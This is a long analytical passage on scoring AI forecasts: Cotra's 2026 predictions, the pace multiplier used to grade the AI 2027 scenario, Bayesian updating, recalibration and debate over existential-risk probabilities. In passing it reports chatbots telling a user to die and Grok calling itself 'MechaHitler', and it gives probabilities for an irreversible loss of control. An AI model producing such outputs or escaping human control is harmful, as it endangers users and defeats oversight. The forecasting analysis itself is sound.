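**Time horizon.** Cotra's January forecast started from about five hours, assumed two doublings a year and raised the result a little. By March she thought it was too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she calculated that the faster trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours, and the 2025 trend alone 54. METR's suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by December. At exactly 100 hours, her January range would score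 25 + 5 × 60, or 325. METR's November update added much longer tasks, so a grader would first have to decide whether results from the new mix count.

**Capabilities index.** Her forecast of 169 is almost the same as the trend's 169.5, since the best score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year. If the index ended the year at 167, she would have missed by 2 points and the trend by 2.5. Her forecast would be good, but it would be almost no evidence of skill beyond extrapolation.

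**Revenue.** Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion combined in August. OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of November plus four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue makes about $118 billion. Cotra's median looks good, but her range was so wide that it receives a 240-point penalty. A range of $90–150 billion would receive a 60-point penalty at the same outcome, and would still beat hers unless revenue ended above $186 billion. Cotra also described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase from $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase. Five times $30.5 billion is about $153 billion, so it is unclear which number she believed.

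**Salience.** The latest reading, 1%, is at the bottom of her range. If Gallup prints an asterisk for December, her score rises from 6 to 11 if the grader counts it as zero, or to 8.5 if the grader counts it as 0.5%.

**Favorability.** Cotra used a poll by David Shor that found 4.4 points more optimism than pessimism. The most recent YouGov result when AI Digest's 2026 survey opened was −11, according to a comment on Manifold's copy of that question. The polls already differed by about as much as her whole forecast range, so switching from one to the other could change her forecast from correct to incorrect.

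AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January. Traders on Manifold bet on the same questions, and their odds that spring give a rough idea of what forecasters expected. However, the traders weren't necessarily the survey's respondents, and they could use later news. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174, five points above Cotra's, and those on the YouGov question implied about −14.

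Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months. According to a trader's comment, the question resolves by fitting a line through every record-setting model in the 12 months up to the latest record, so one odd measurement matters less than it would in a question about the longest horizon in December. The drawback is that two people who expect the same horizon in December can give different answers, because a horizon that stays at five hours until autumn and then jumps to 20 produces a different line from one that rises steadily to 20.

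Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Of the easier tasks, AI had played a Pokémon game well enough and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder tasks, only publishing a paper in a top mathematics journal was in doubt. AI had proved new results, but people questioned whether it could explain them well enough to write the paper.

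Assuming the other seven tasks end the year as they stood in August, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.04 if the party and the video count as successes and the paper doesn't. It will be 0.22 if only the paper does. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 0.16, so her record could look excellent or mediocre depending on how those three tasks are judged.

Her forecasts for extreme outcomes in 2026 are even harder to grade. She gave 10% to nearly full automation of AI research, 5% to AI that beats the top human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could sustain itself without people, and 0.5% to an irreversible loss of control. If none happens, her average Brier score will be 0.003, and someone who gave 0% to all four would score a perfect 0. She expected the later outcomes to come mainly through the automation of AI research, so if all four failed to happen, that would be little more evidence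 about her forecasting than if one did.

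## Grading a whole scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* attaches almost no probabilities to its claims, so graders can't give it a Brier score. They can still compare the pace of real events with the story's. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this on the AI Futures Project's blog on 12 February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025.

Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait a while, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and stretches or shrinks the rest of its timeline to match. This relative speed is the pace multiplier, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast as the scenario predicted.

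### From one measurement to a pace

The simplest formula that fits this definition is

pace = (actual value − starting value) ÷ (predicted value − starting value)

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software tasks that OpenAI later found to be faulty, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score therefore rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which is 19% of the predicted pace.

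By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario's forecast was a rise of 2.6 points a month for five months. The score actually rose 8.9 points in nine months, or about one point a month, which is 38% of the forecast pace. That grade had doubled in four months, so an early grade from one benchmark isn't very reliable.

Subtraction works badly for quantities that grow by doubling. Suppose a scenario predicts eightfold growth and the real figure is fourfold. The formula gives 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, although reality has completed two of the three doublings, or 67%. A version based on time avoids this:

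pace = months the scenario needed to reach today's level ÷ months that have really passed

For example, the scenario had AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace was 33%.

The grader also has to know which path counts as the prediction. For METR's 80% time horizon, the AI Futures Project calculated a pace of 1.04, slightly faster than predicted, against a typical run of its original model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Against the mistaken curve that the team had shared as a graph, the same measurements gave a pace of 0.66, about a third slower than predicted.

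### How the weights change the headline

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions, grouped them into categories and averaged the categories. They estimated that reality was moving at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether they used means or medians, and chose "roughly 65%" as the headline figure. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The individual average is higher partly because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the largest training run, since the team doubted that anyone had gone far beyond GPT-4.5. If those seven predictions averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. The headline figure would then be 62% if computing power had a fifth of the weight, and 53% if it were left out.

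The team prefers categories because it is more confident about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and publishing both results lets readers disagree. But the choice moves the forecast dates by months, so it is safer to set the weights before looking at the outcomes.

Averaging speeds also tends to understate delays. If one claim runs at 100% of the forecast pace and another at 50%, the average pace of 75% implies that a 12-month wait will become 16 months. The two claims would actually take 12 and 24 months, an average of 18, and a scenario that depends on both would take 24.

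### Moving the dates

To convert a pace into a date, the forecaster divides the time between publication and the predicted event:

new date = publication date + (months from publication to the event ÷ pace)

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Its takeoff, the climb from full automation of coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those figures become 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to May 2029.

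| Pace | Takeoff begins (January 2027 in the story) | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | Superintelligence (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |

These dates are based on the pace staying the same. The AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and in the human research workforce to slow down, which would delay the takeoff further. To estimate the delay, the team first set its newer model so that the takeoff would happen on the stretched dates without the slowdown. When it then added the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help with designing better hardware, which would make the takeoff earlier.

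Even the later dates were earlier than the team's other forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 at the time, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They treated the pace as one more forecasting method alongside their models.

### From 65% to ahead of schedule

The AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August it gave a range of 70% to 90%, and calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

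Some of the change may come from grading a different list of predictions. In August the team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading AI company because it lacked data. It graded the research speed-up from public and internal AI models separately. If SWE-bench, at 19%, was one of 15 items with a mean of 75%, removing it alone would raise the mean to 79%. Removing computing predictions that were on schedule would lower the mean, so the net effect is unclear.

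Dropping old items makes sense when estimating the current speed, but a grade for the scenario as a forecast should keep them, because otherwise its early misses aren't counted.

In November 2026 the grade for AI-driven acceleration changed dramatically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then multiply the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. They concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It had reached in 19 months from publication a level that the scenario placed at 24 months, so the time formula gives a pace of 24 ÷ 19, or 126%.

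The scenario's own figure for the end of 2026, 1.9, covers only research on software, so it isn't directly comparable to 1.7. If software and computing power each contribute half of AI progress, software research that goes 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.45 times as fast.

The five-month lead is much less certain than the grades for revenue or test scores. METR also recalculated the acceleration under other assumptions, such as how hard the test questions are, and got values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). At 1.1, AI would be adding about 8% to the pace of progress, which would put this item far behind the scenario.

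### When the starting point was wrong

Nine months earlier, research speed-up had been the scenario's worst result, with a pace of about 17%. After writing the scenario, the team saw a new randomized trial from METR in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, and it decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so nine months of real improvement barely counted toward the pace.

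In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh. The objection has some merit. The level of speed-up was behind the scenario, but the rate of improvement may not have been, and one multiplier can't show both.

Suppose a quantity always improves at exactly the scenario's speed but starts eight months behind. After nine months it has reached the level the scenario gave for month one, so its pace is 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. After 19 months its pace is 11 ÷ 19, or 58%, although its speed has not changed. Using the 11% pace to stretch the scenario's dates would move an event from January 2027 to January 2041, but the correct date is September 2027. A grader can avoid this error by reporting the delay in months alongside the recent rate of change.

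### Claims without numbers

The AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, but many of them are easy to satisfy. The scenario predicted advertisements for AI assistants that could order a burrito. The team counted this as correct because OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT agent showed it booking a trip. The scenario also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The team didn't think this had been especially common, but judged the prediction right in spirit because people were using agents more autonomously.

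Other passages described what was already happening when the scenario was published. For example, it describes how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour, which the team acknowledged was already being done. Such passages make the scenario more believable, but they shouldn't count as successful forecasts.

The team marked some claims down. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead among American companies looked more like zero to two months. The scenario also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die, but xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". The team listed this as only a potential counterexample because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, and Grok's was partly prompted in this way.

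In August the AI Futures Project judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 to be more of a miss. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a high priority, and the AI Futures Project thought it would have heard if that had happened. The section was close on the gap between Chinese models and the best American ones, which it put at about six months. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggested about seven.

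Readers questioned several of the favourable grades. The team had cited new risk classifications at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that AI's ability to help with biological weapons was on track. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing stronger protections. Another asked how predictions about Agent-1, the scenario's model for late 2025, could be mostly correct when the team's own graph showed Agent-1 with a time horizon of between a week and a month. A third had understood "frequently updated" to mean daily or weekly retraining. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario doesn't introduce continual learning until early 2027, but the phrase could easily be read either way.

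Public opinion counts for little in the grade. The February post doesn't discuss it, and in August the team called its prediction about salience its "biggest predictive error". The team also said that AI seemed much more salient than a year before and wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. The team may be right, but its impression could have the same bias as AI Digest's respondents.

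There is a reasonable argument for leaving public opinion out of the grade when the purpose is to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, because public worry doesn't make AI more capable. The scenario's claims about the public then need a separate grade. Otherwise, readers would think a headline of 75% meant that the backlash was three-quarters of the way along its predicted path, when the poll the team chose had barely moved.

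### Outside gradings

Outsiders had tried to grade the scenario before its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from early October, concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, against a predicted 85%, and about 62% on OSWorld, the test of computer use, against a predicted 65%. Another system reached 70% a few days later.

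Commenters estimated very different slowdowns from the same data. One noted that a month's delay is large when the prediction was only four months old, and put progress at 20–25% slower than predicted. Another calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five, which is two points a month instead of three, or 33% slower. At the even slower recent rate, the score would take about seven more months to reach 85%, which the commenter described as over 60% slower.

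Much of the disagreement was about which scores to count. Some of the SWE-bench results came from running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best, which costs more. The post gave Claude Opus 4.1's score as 80%, while the AI Futures Project later used 74.5%. A rise from 70.3%, which an earlier model had scored with parallel attempts, to 80% in August is a pace of 66%, compared with 19% from the project's figures.

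The OSWorld prediction was about the original test, but the new scores came from a revised version. One model had scored 28% on the original and 36% on the revision, while another had scored 38% on the original and 31% on the revision, so nobody could convert scores between the two versions. The commenter who had called the result a huge miss withdrew the claim that growth was obviously slower.

The phrase "33% slower" also led to a calculation error. If the rate is a third lower, events need 50% more time, which moves January 2027 to November 2027. The post's author added only 33% more time and got August 2027. Stating the pace as a multiplier, here 0.67, prevents this mistake.

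After the project published its 65%, one reader posted an estimate of 70% from ChatGPT, with a range of 60–80%, and another suggested 75–80%. Both readers had already seen the official grade, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the grade was right. A better check would be for several people to grade the same claims separately, without seeing the authors' results.

### Why a slow pace doesn't refute the forecast

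The team had expected a pace below 1 because the scenario was faster than the members' medians, so such a pace is not necessarily a failed prediction. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030. The middle of 2030 is 63 months after publication, and in the scenario the superhuman coder arrives after 23, so a constant pace of 37% would have matched his median. The measured pace of 65% was slower than the scenario but much faster than he expected.

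A grader would need an advance forecast of the pace itself to test the team's probabilities. A forecaster might give a median of 0.6 and an 80% range from 0.3 to 1.1, which the grader could then grade using the pinball loss or the interval score. The whole scenario would still supply only one outcome.

The early grades are also weak evidence about the scenario's main claim, that AI research will speed up enormously during 2027. One commenter on the October post, who doubted that claim, said his technical expectations only began to differ from the scenario's at the start of 2027. Suppose a believer in the takeoff had given a 60% chance to events in 2025 going roughly as they did, and a sceptic had given 50%. Someone who initially gave the believer a 20% chance of being right should now give 23%. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident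 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

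## Correcting the next forecast

A bad score shows that a forecast missed, but not what to change next time. A forecaster can shift probability from one scenario to another, widen the ranges around predicted numbers, or adjust every stated probability with a correction formula. The formula requires far more results than most AI forecasters have.

### Shifting probability between scenarios

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a set of scenarios after new evidence:

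new probability = (old probability × chance of the evidence in that scenario) ÷ (sum of these products over all scenarios)

Suppose a forecaster gives slow AI progress a 30% probability, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 20% (these numbers are invented). METR then reports that a leading company is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, as it reported about Anthropic in November 2026.

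| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of such a report | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Product | 1.5% | 10% | 12% |
| After the report | 6% | 43% | 51% |

The products add up to 23.5%, and dividing each one by that total gives the last row.

This calculation ignores the chance that the measurement is wrong. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method is unsound, and that an unsound method would produce this result 30% of the time in any scenario. The chances in the second row then become 17.5%, 25% and 45%, and the final probability of rapid progress is 34% instead of 51%.

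Bayes' rule suits scenarios that cover every possible future without overlapping. The forecaster should write down the chances in the second row before the evidence arrives, because afterwards it is easy to believe that one's favourite scenario predicted it. Updating fully on two related pieces of evidence, such as METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index, counts some of the information twice.

The rule can also raise a scenario's probability when none of the scenarios fits the evidence. If the evidence had a 2% chance under slow progress and a 1% chance under each of the other two scenarios, the probability of slow progress would rise from 30% to 46%, but the forecaster probably needs a fourth scenario.

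### Widening the ranges

In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast of 2025 revenue was too low by a factor of 1.9. Ratios work better than differences here because revenue grows multiplicatively.

Suppose the forecaster now predicts a median of $250 billion for the end of 2027. If the next error is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the last one, dividing and multiplying the median by 1.9 gives a 50% range of $132 billion to $475 billion, though one past error is too little data to say much more.

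Now suppose there are five past errors, with outcomes 1.9, 1.3, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.7 times the forecasts. Only the first is real. If the sixth error comes from the same process, it has a one-in-six chance of being the largest, so the range from $132 billion to $475 billion is now an 83% range.

A formula that uses all five errors gives a similar answer:

s = √(Σ (ln e)² ÷ n)

Here e is each ratio and n is the number of errors. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve around zero, an 80% range runs from the median divided by a factor of 2.718^(ks) to the median multiplied by that factor. The multiplier k is 1.48 for five errors and falls toward 1.28 as the number of errors grows. In this example s is 0.365 and the factor is 1.71, so the range is $146 billion to $429 billion.

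The forecaster should also check whether the errors are mostly in one direction. These forecasts were about 9% too low on average, which is small compared with the scatter of the errors, so the median can stay where it is. If all five had been too low, raising the median would make more sense than widening the range in both directions.

Some errors have causes that the forecaster can remove. An outdated starting value accounted for a factor of 1.36 in the 2025 miss, and underestimated growth accounted for the remaining 1.4. A forecaster who now checks the starting value could replace the factor of 1.9 with 1.4, which would narrow the 80% range to between $168 billion and $373 billion. But forecasters can find an excuse for almost any miss afterwards, so they should make this correction only for causes they have actually removed.

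The past errors used to correct a forecast must come from similar forecasts made about as far ahead. They must also involve different outcomes. Cotra and the survey made similar errors about 2025 revenue, so Cotra's error adds little information to the survey's.

### Remapping probabilities

A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time could say something lower than 90%. A recalibration curve makes this kind of adjustment for every probability at once. The logistic form is

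ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the original probability and p′ is the corrected one. If b is below 1, the curve pulls probabilities towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence. If b is above 1, it pushes them towards 0% and 100%. The constant a raises or lowers all of them.

In the invented record of 100 forecasts used earlier to explain Murphy's split, events given probabilities of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% happened 15%, 40%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best fit has a = −0.22 and b = 0.59, so 10% becomes 18%, 30% becomes 33%, 70% becomes 57% and 90% becomes 74%.

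| Independent resolved questions | 95% margin on b |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.61 |
| 100 | ±0.27 |
| 400 | ±0.14 |
| 800 | ±0.10 |

With 100 questions, this forecaster can be fairly sure of being overconfident, since b is well below 1, but the right replacement for a 90% forecast could still be anywhere from 57% to 87%. I would want several hundred questions before using the corrected numbers, far more than AI Digest's survey can supply.

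The forecaster should test the curve on questions that were not used to fit it. Even a good curve may fail on a new subject, because someone who is overconfident about elections could be underconfident about AI benchmarks.

### When revisions are too large or too small

Forecasters who expect to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Suppose a forecast stands at 40% and will move to either 60% or 20% after a test. If the two results are equally likely, 40% is right. If the forecaster thinks the result that leads to 60% has a two-thirds chance, the forecast should already be 47%. The direction of a rational forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable. Many small revisions in the same direction suggest underreaction to news, and repeated reversals suggest overreaction.

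Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned part of this idea into a test that works without knowing what the forecaster should have believed. It compares two quantities:

- movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²
- fall in uncertainty = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

Here p₀ is the first probability and p_T is the last. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. In a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁), which averages zero if the next forecast equals the current one on average.

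Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. That chance starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is therefore 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

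Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty, so people changed their minds more than they should have given what they learned. Those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting can also produce extra movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole 20%.

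*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. AI forecasters regularly get weak signals, such as one more benchmark score, so they may change their forecasts too much in ordinary months and too little after an important result.

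The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves adds 0.25 of movement on average, so reaching 3 takes about 12 questions, or about 33 if they start at 10%.

A single series of forecasts can be evidence of too much movement but never of too little. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and it began on 24 February. Across those forecasts and the outcome, movement was 0.16 and the fall in uncertainty was 0.22. A rational forecaster could easily produce the same numbers, even though they look like underreaction.

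### Revisions of AI timelines

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. METR had revised its test suite, and new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

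Late 2029 was almost four years away. By a rough calculation, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts that to a little under three years, and lowering the required horizon to a third of its earlier value removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. Together, the two changes bring the date close to mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to both, so Kokotajlo may have counted some of the same evidence twice. He may also have learned something by using the model that METR's measurement didn't capture.

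His longer record comes from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, with the April 2026 shift added. The first two dates are rough reconstructions from his Metaculus forecasts, and the third was for a "point of no return".

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
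| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |

The median moved earlier four times in a row, then later four times, then earlier once. Underreaction would produce runs like this, but they are weak evidence of it, because nine changes that each had an even chance of going either way would have two or fewer reversals about 14% of the time.

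Even a rational forecaster's median date can drift predictably. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 15% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, their median date is always a little over four years away, so it slips by a year every year. The forecasts are still rational, because each year there was a 15% chance that the event would happen and the date would move earlier instead.

Augenblick and Rabin's test can't be applied directly to median dates. For an average date, they show that any series of revisions could be rational unless we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. A median does provide one probability. For example, Kokotajlo's December forecast implied a 50% chance of an automated coder by late 2029. But the test always gives zero for a revision that starts from 50%, however large the revision is. Forecasters' updates would be more useful if each one gave the probability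 of the same event by the same date.

The later updates aren't directly comparable either. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates, but it had also begun assuming that nobody slows AI down. It had added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Both roughly agreed with the time-horizon method, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

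The November update was about a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues write that Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and that all of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Suppose his probability that it arrives by the end of 2027 rose from 30% to 60%. His odds would have risen from 3:7 to 3:2, so he would be treating the new evidence as 3.5 times as likely if such a system is coming by then as if it is not. That is a strong but not absurd reading of a measurement that METR itself considers so uncertain.

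Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, the writer said they expected another year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average, "or else we're messing something up". They added that uncertainty could still grow if the forecast dates moved later, because the probability would spread over more years. This fits Augenblick and Rabin's result, which also holds only on average.

Metaculus has more forecasters but similar problems. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) defines "weakly general" AI as a system that passes a fixed list of tests. In August 2025, the median forecast was April 2027, with a 25% chance by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by June 2030. In the second half of 2026, the median was September 2027, a shift of only about five months.

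That small change understates how much the forecast moved. The old forecast gave a 25% chance that such a system would exist by the end of January 2026, and none did. Removing that 25% and rescaling the rest moves the median to somewhere in the second half of 2028, even without other news. New evidence or new forecasters must therefore have brought the median forward by about a year.

The median forecast for a more demanding "general AI system" moved further. It was April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and April 2033 a year later, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. By the second half of 2026 it was back to November 2030. Forecasters may have overreacted to a slow year and then to a fast one. But their number also grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, and three readings are too few to tell whether people changed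 their minds or the mix of forecasters changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the membership problem by surveying the same panel repeatedly. Between the two rounds on AI's impact by 2040, 15% of panelists raised their estimate by more than one level out of ten and 11% lowered it by that much. If the average rises again in the next few rounds, that would be better evidence of underreaction than the timelines above.

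### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of existential risk from AI are beyond correction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept such estimates as research but argue that governments shouldn't act on them. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, such as by limiting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and a number alone isn't enough. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, for example, people would ask for their evidence.

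One possible justification for a forecast is a record of similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

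A forecaster could also rely on an accepted theory, but nobody has a model of AI comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Estimates based on the computing power of the human brain rest on assumptions with much less support, and they don't cover loss of control.

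That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, which normally help us choose between forecasters, fail to do so for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows the same probabilities but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that showing the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

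Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, I get about 110,000 questions for the logarithmic score. If every question had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 would be enough. Five or six of those events would happen, compared with the eleven that a constant 1% forecast implies. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions about AI disasters, and a good record on rare earthquakes would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, so their practical conclusion still holds.

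They also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the high end of their range, because a forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinite penalty. This is only partly right. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, 3.4%. That is far above the middle value, but it is the chance of the event given everything this person believes, so it isn't inflated.

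Defenders of these forecasts say that giving numbers makes people accountable. "A serious risk" can mean 1% to one reader and 30% to another, so nobody can show that a writer who used the phrase was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that numbers can be just as confusing. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. For extinction, accountability has to come from forecasts of earlier events, since nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

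Another defence is that many decisions need only relative comparisons. An official with money for one of two safety programmes needs to know which removes more risk, and the answer may be the same whether the total risk is 0.4% or 3%. But relative comparisons don't help with deciding whether to restrict AI at all, which is the decision Narayanan and Kapoor care most about.

The best reply, I think, is that refusing to estimate a risk is also a judgment about it. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. It is worth the cost if

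probability × 0.1 × $10 trillion > $10 billion

which means a probability above 1%. A government that rejects the rule for reasons of cost is acting as if the probability is lower, whether or not anyone has written a number down. Narayanan and Kapoor make unquantified forecasts of their own when they say that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk. They answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom, but that depends partly on how dangerous it would be to wait for proof.

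The same calculation shows where Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If the rule cost $1 billion, it would pay for itself at any probability above 0.1%, so people who put the risk at 0.4% and 3% could both support it. At $10 billion the threshold would be 1% and they would disagree, and no track record can show whose estimate to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. For expensive measures, an official can at least publish the break-even probability and the reasons for thinking the risk is above or below it.

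### From next year's events to the end of the century

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, because good forecasters can build a track record on them. It is harder to judge how much that record should count when the same people forecast the distant future.

There is little direct evidence of how accurate forecasts covering ten years or more tend to be. For *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts of this kind, but most were too vague to assess or lacked probabilities.

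Tetlock and Karvetski's study of judgments made in 1988 and 1997 is more informative. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where specialists had no advantage in the short run. Short-range skill was therefore some guide to long-range skill within the same subject. But borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and have base rates, which makes them much easier to forecast 25 years ahead than a technology that doesn't exist yet.

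A forecaster's short-range record on AI is relevant to only part of a long-range claim. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superintelligent AI by 2100 at 60%, and the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives at 5%, for a total of 3%. An excellent record of forecasting benchmark results might persuade others to trust the 60%, or even to raise it. But benchmark results barely affect the 5% estimate, so raising the 60% to 100% would bring the total to only 5%.
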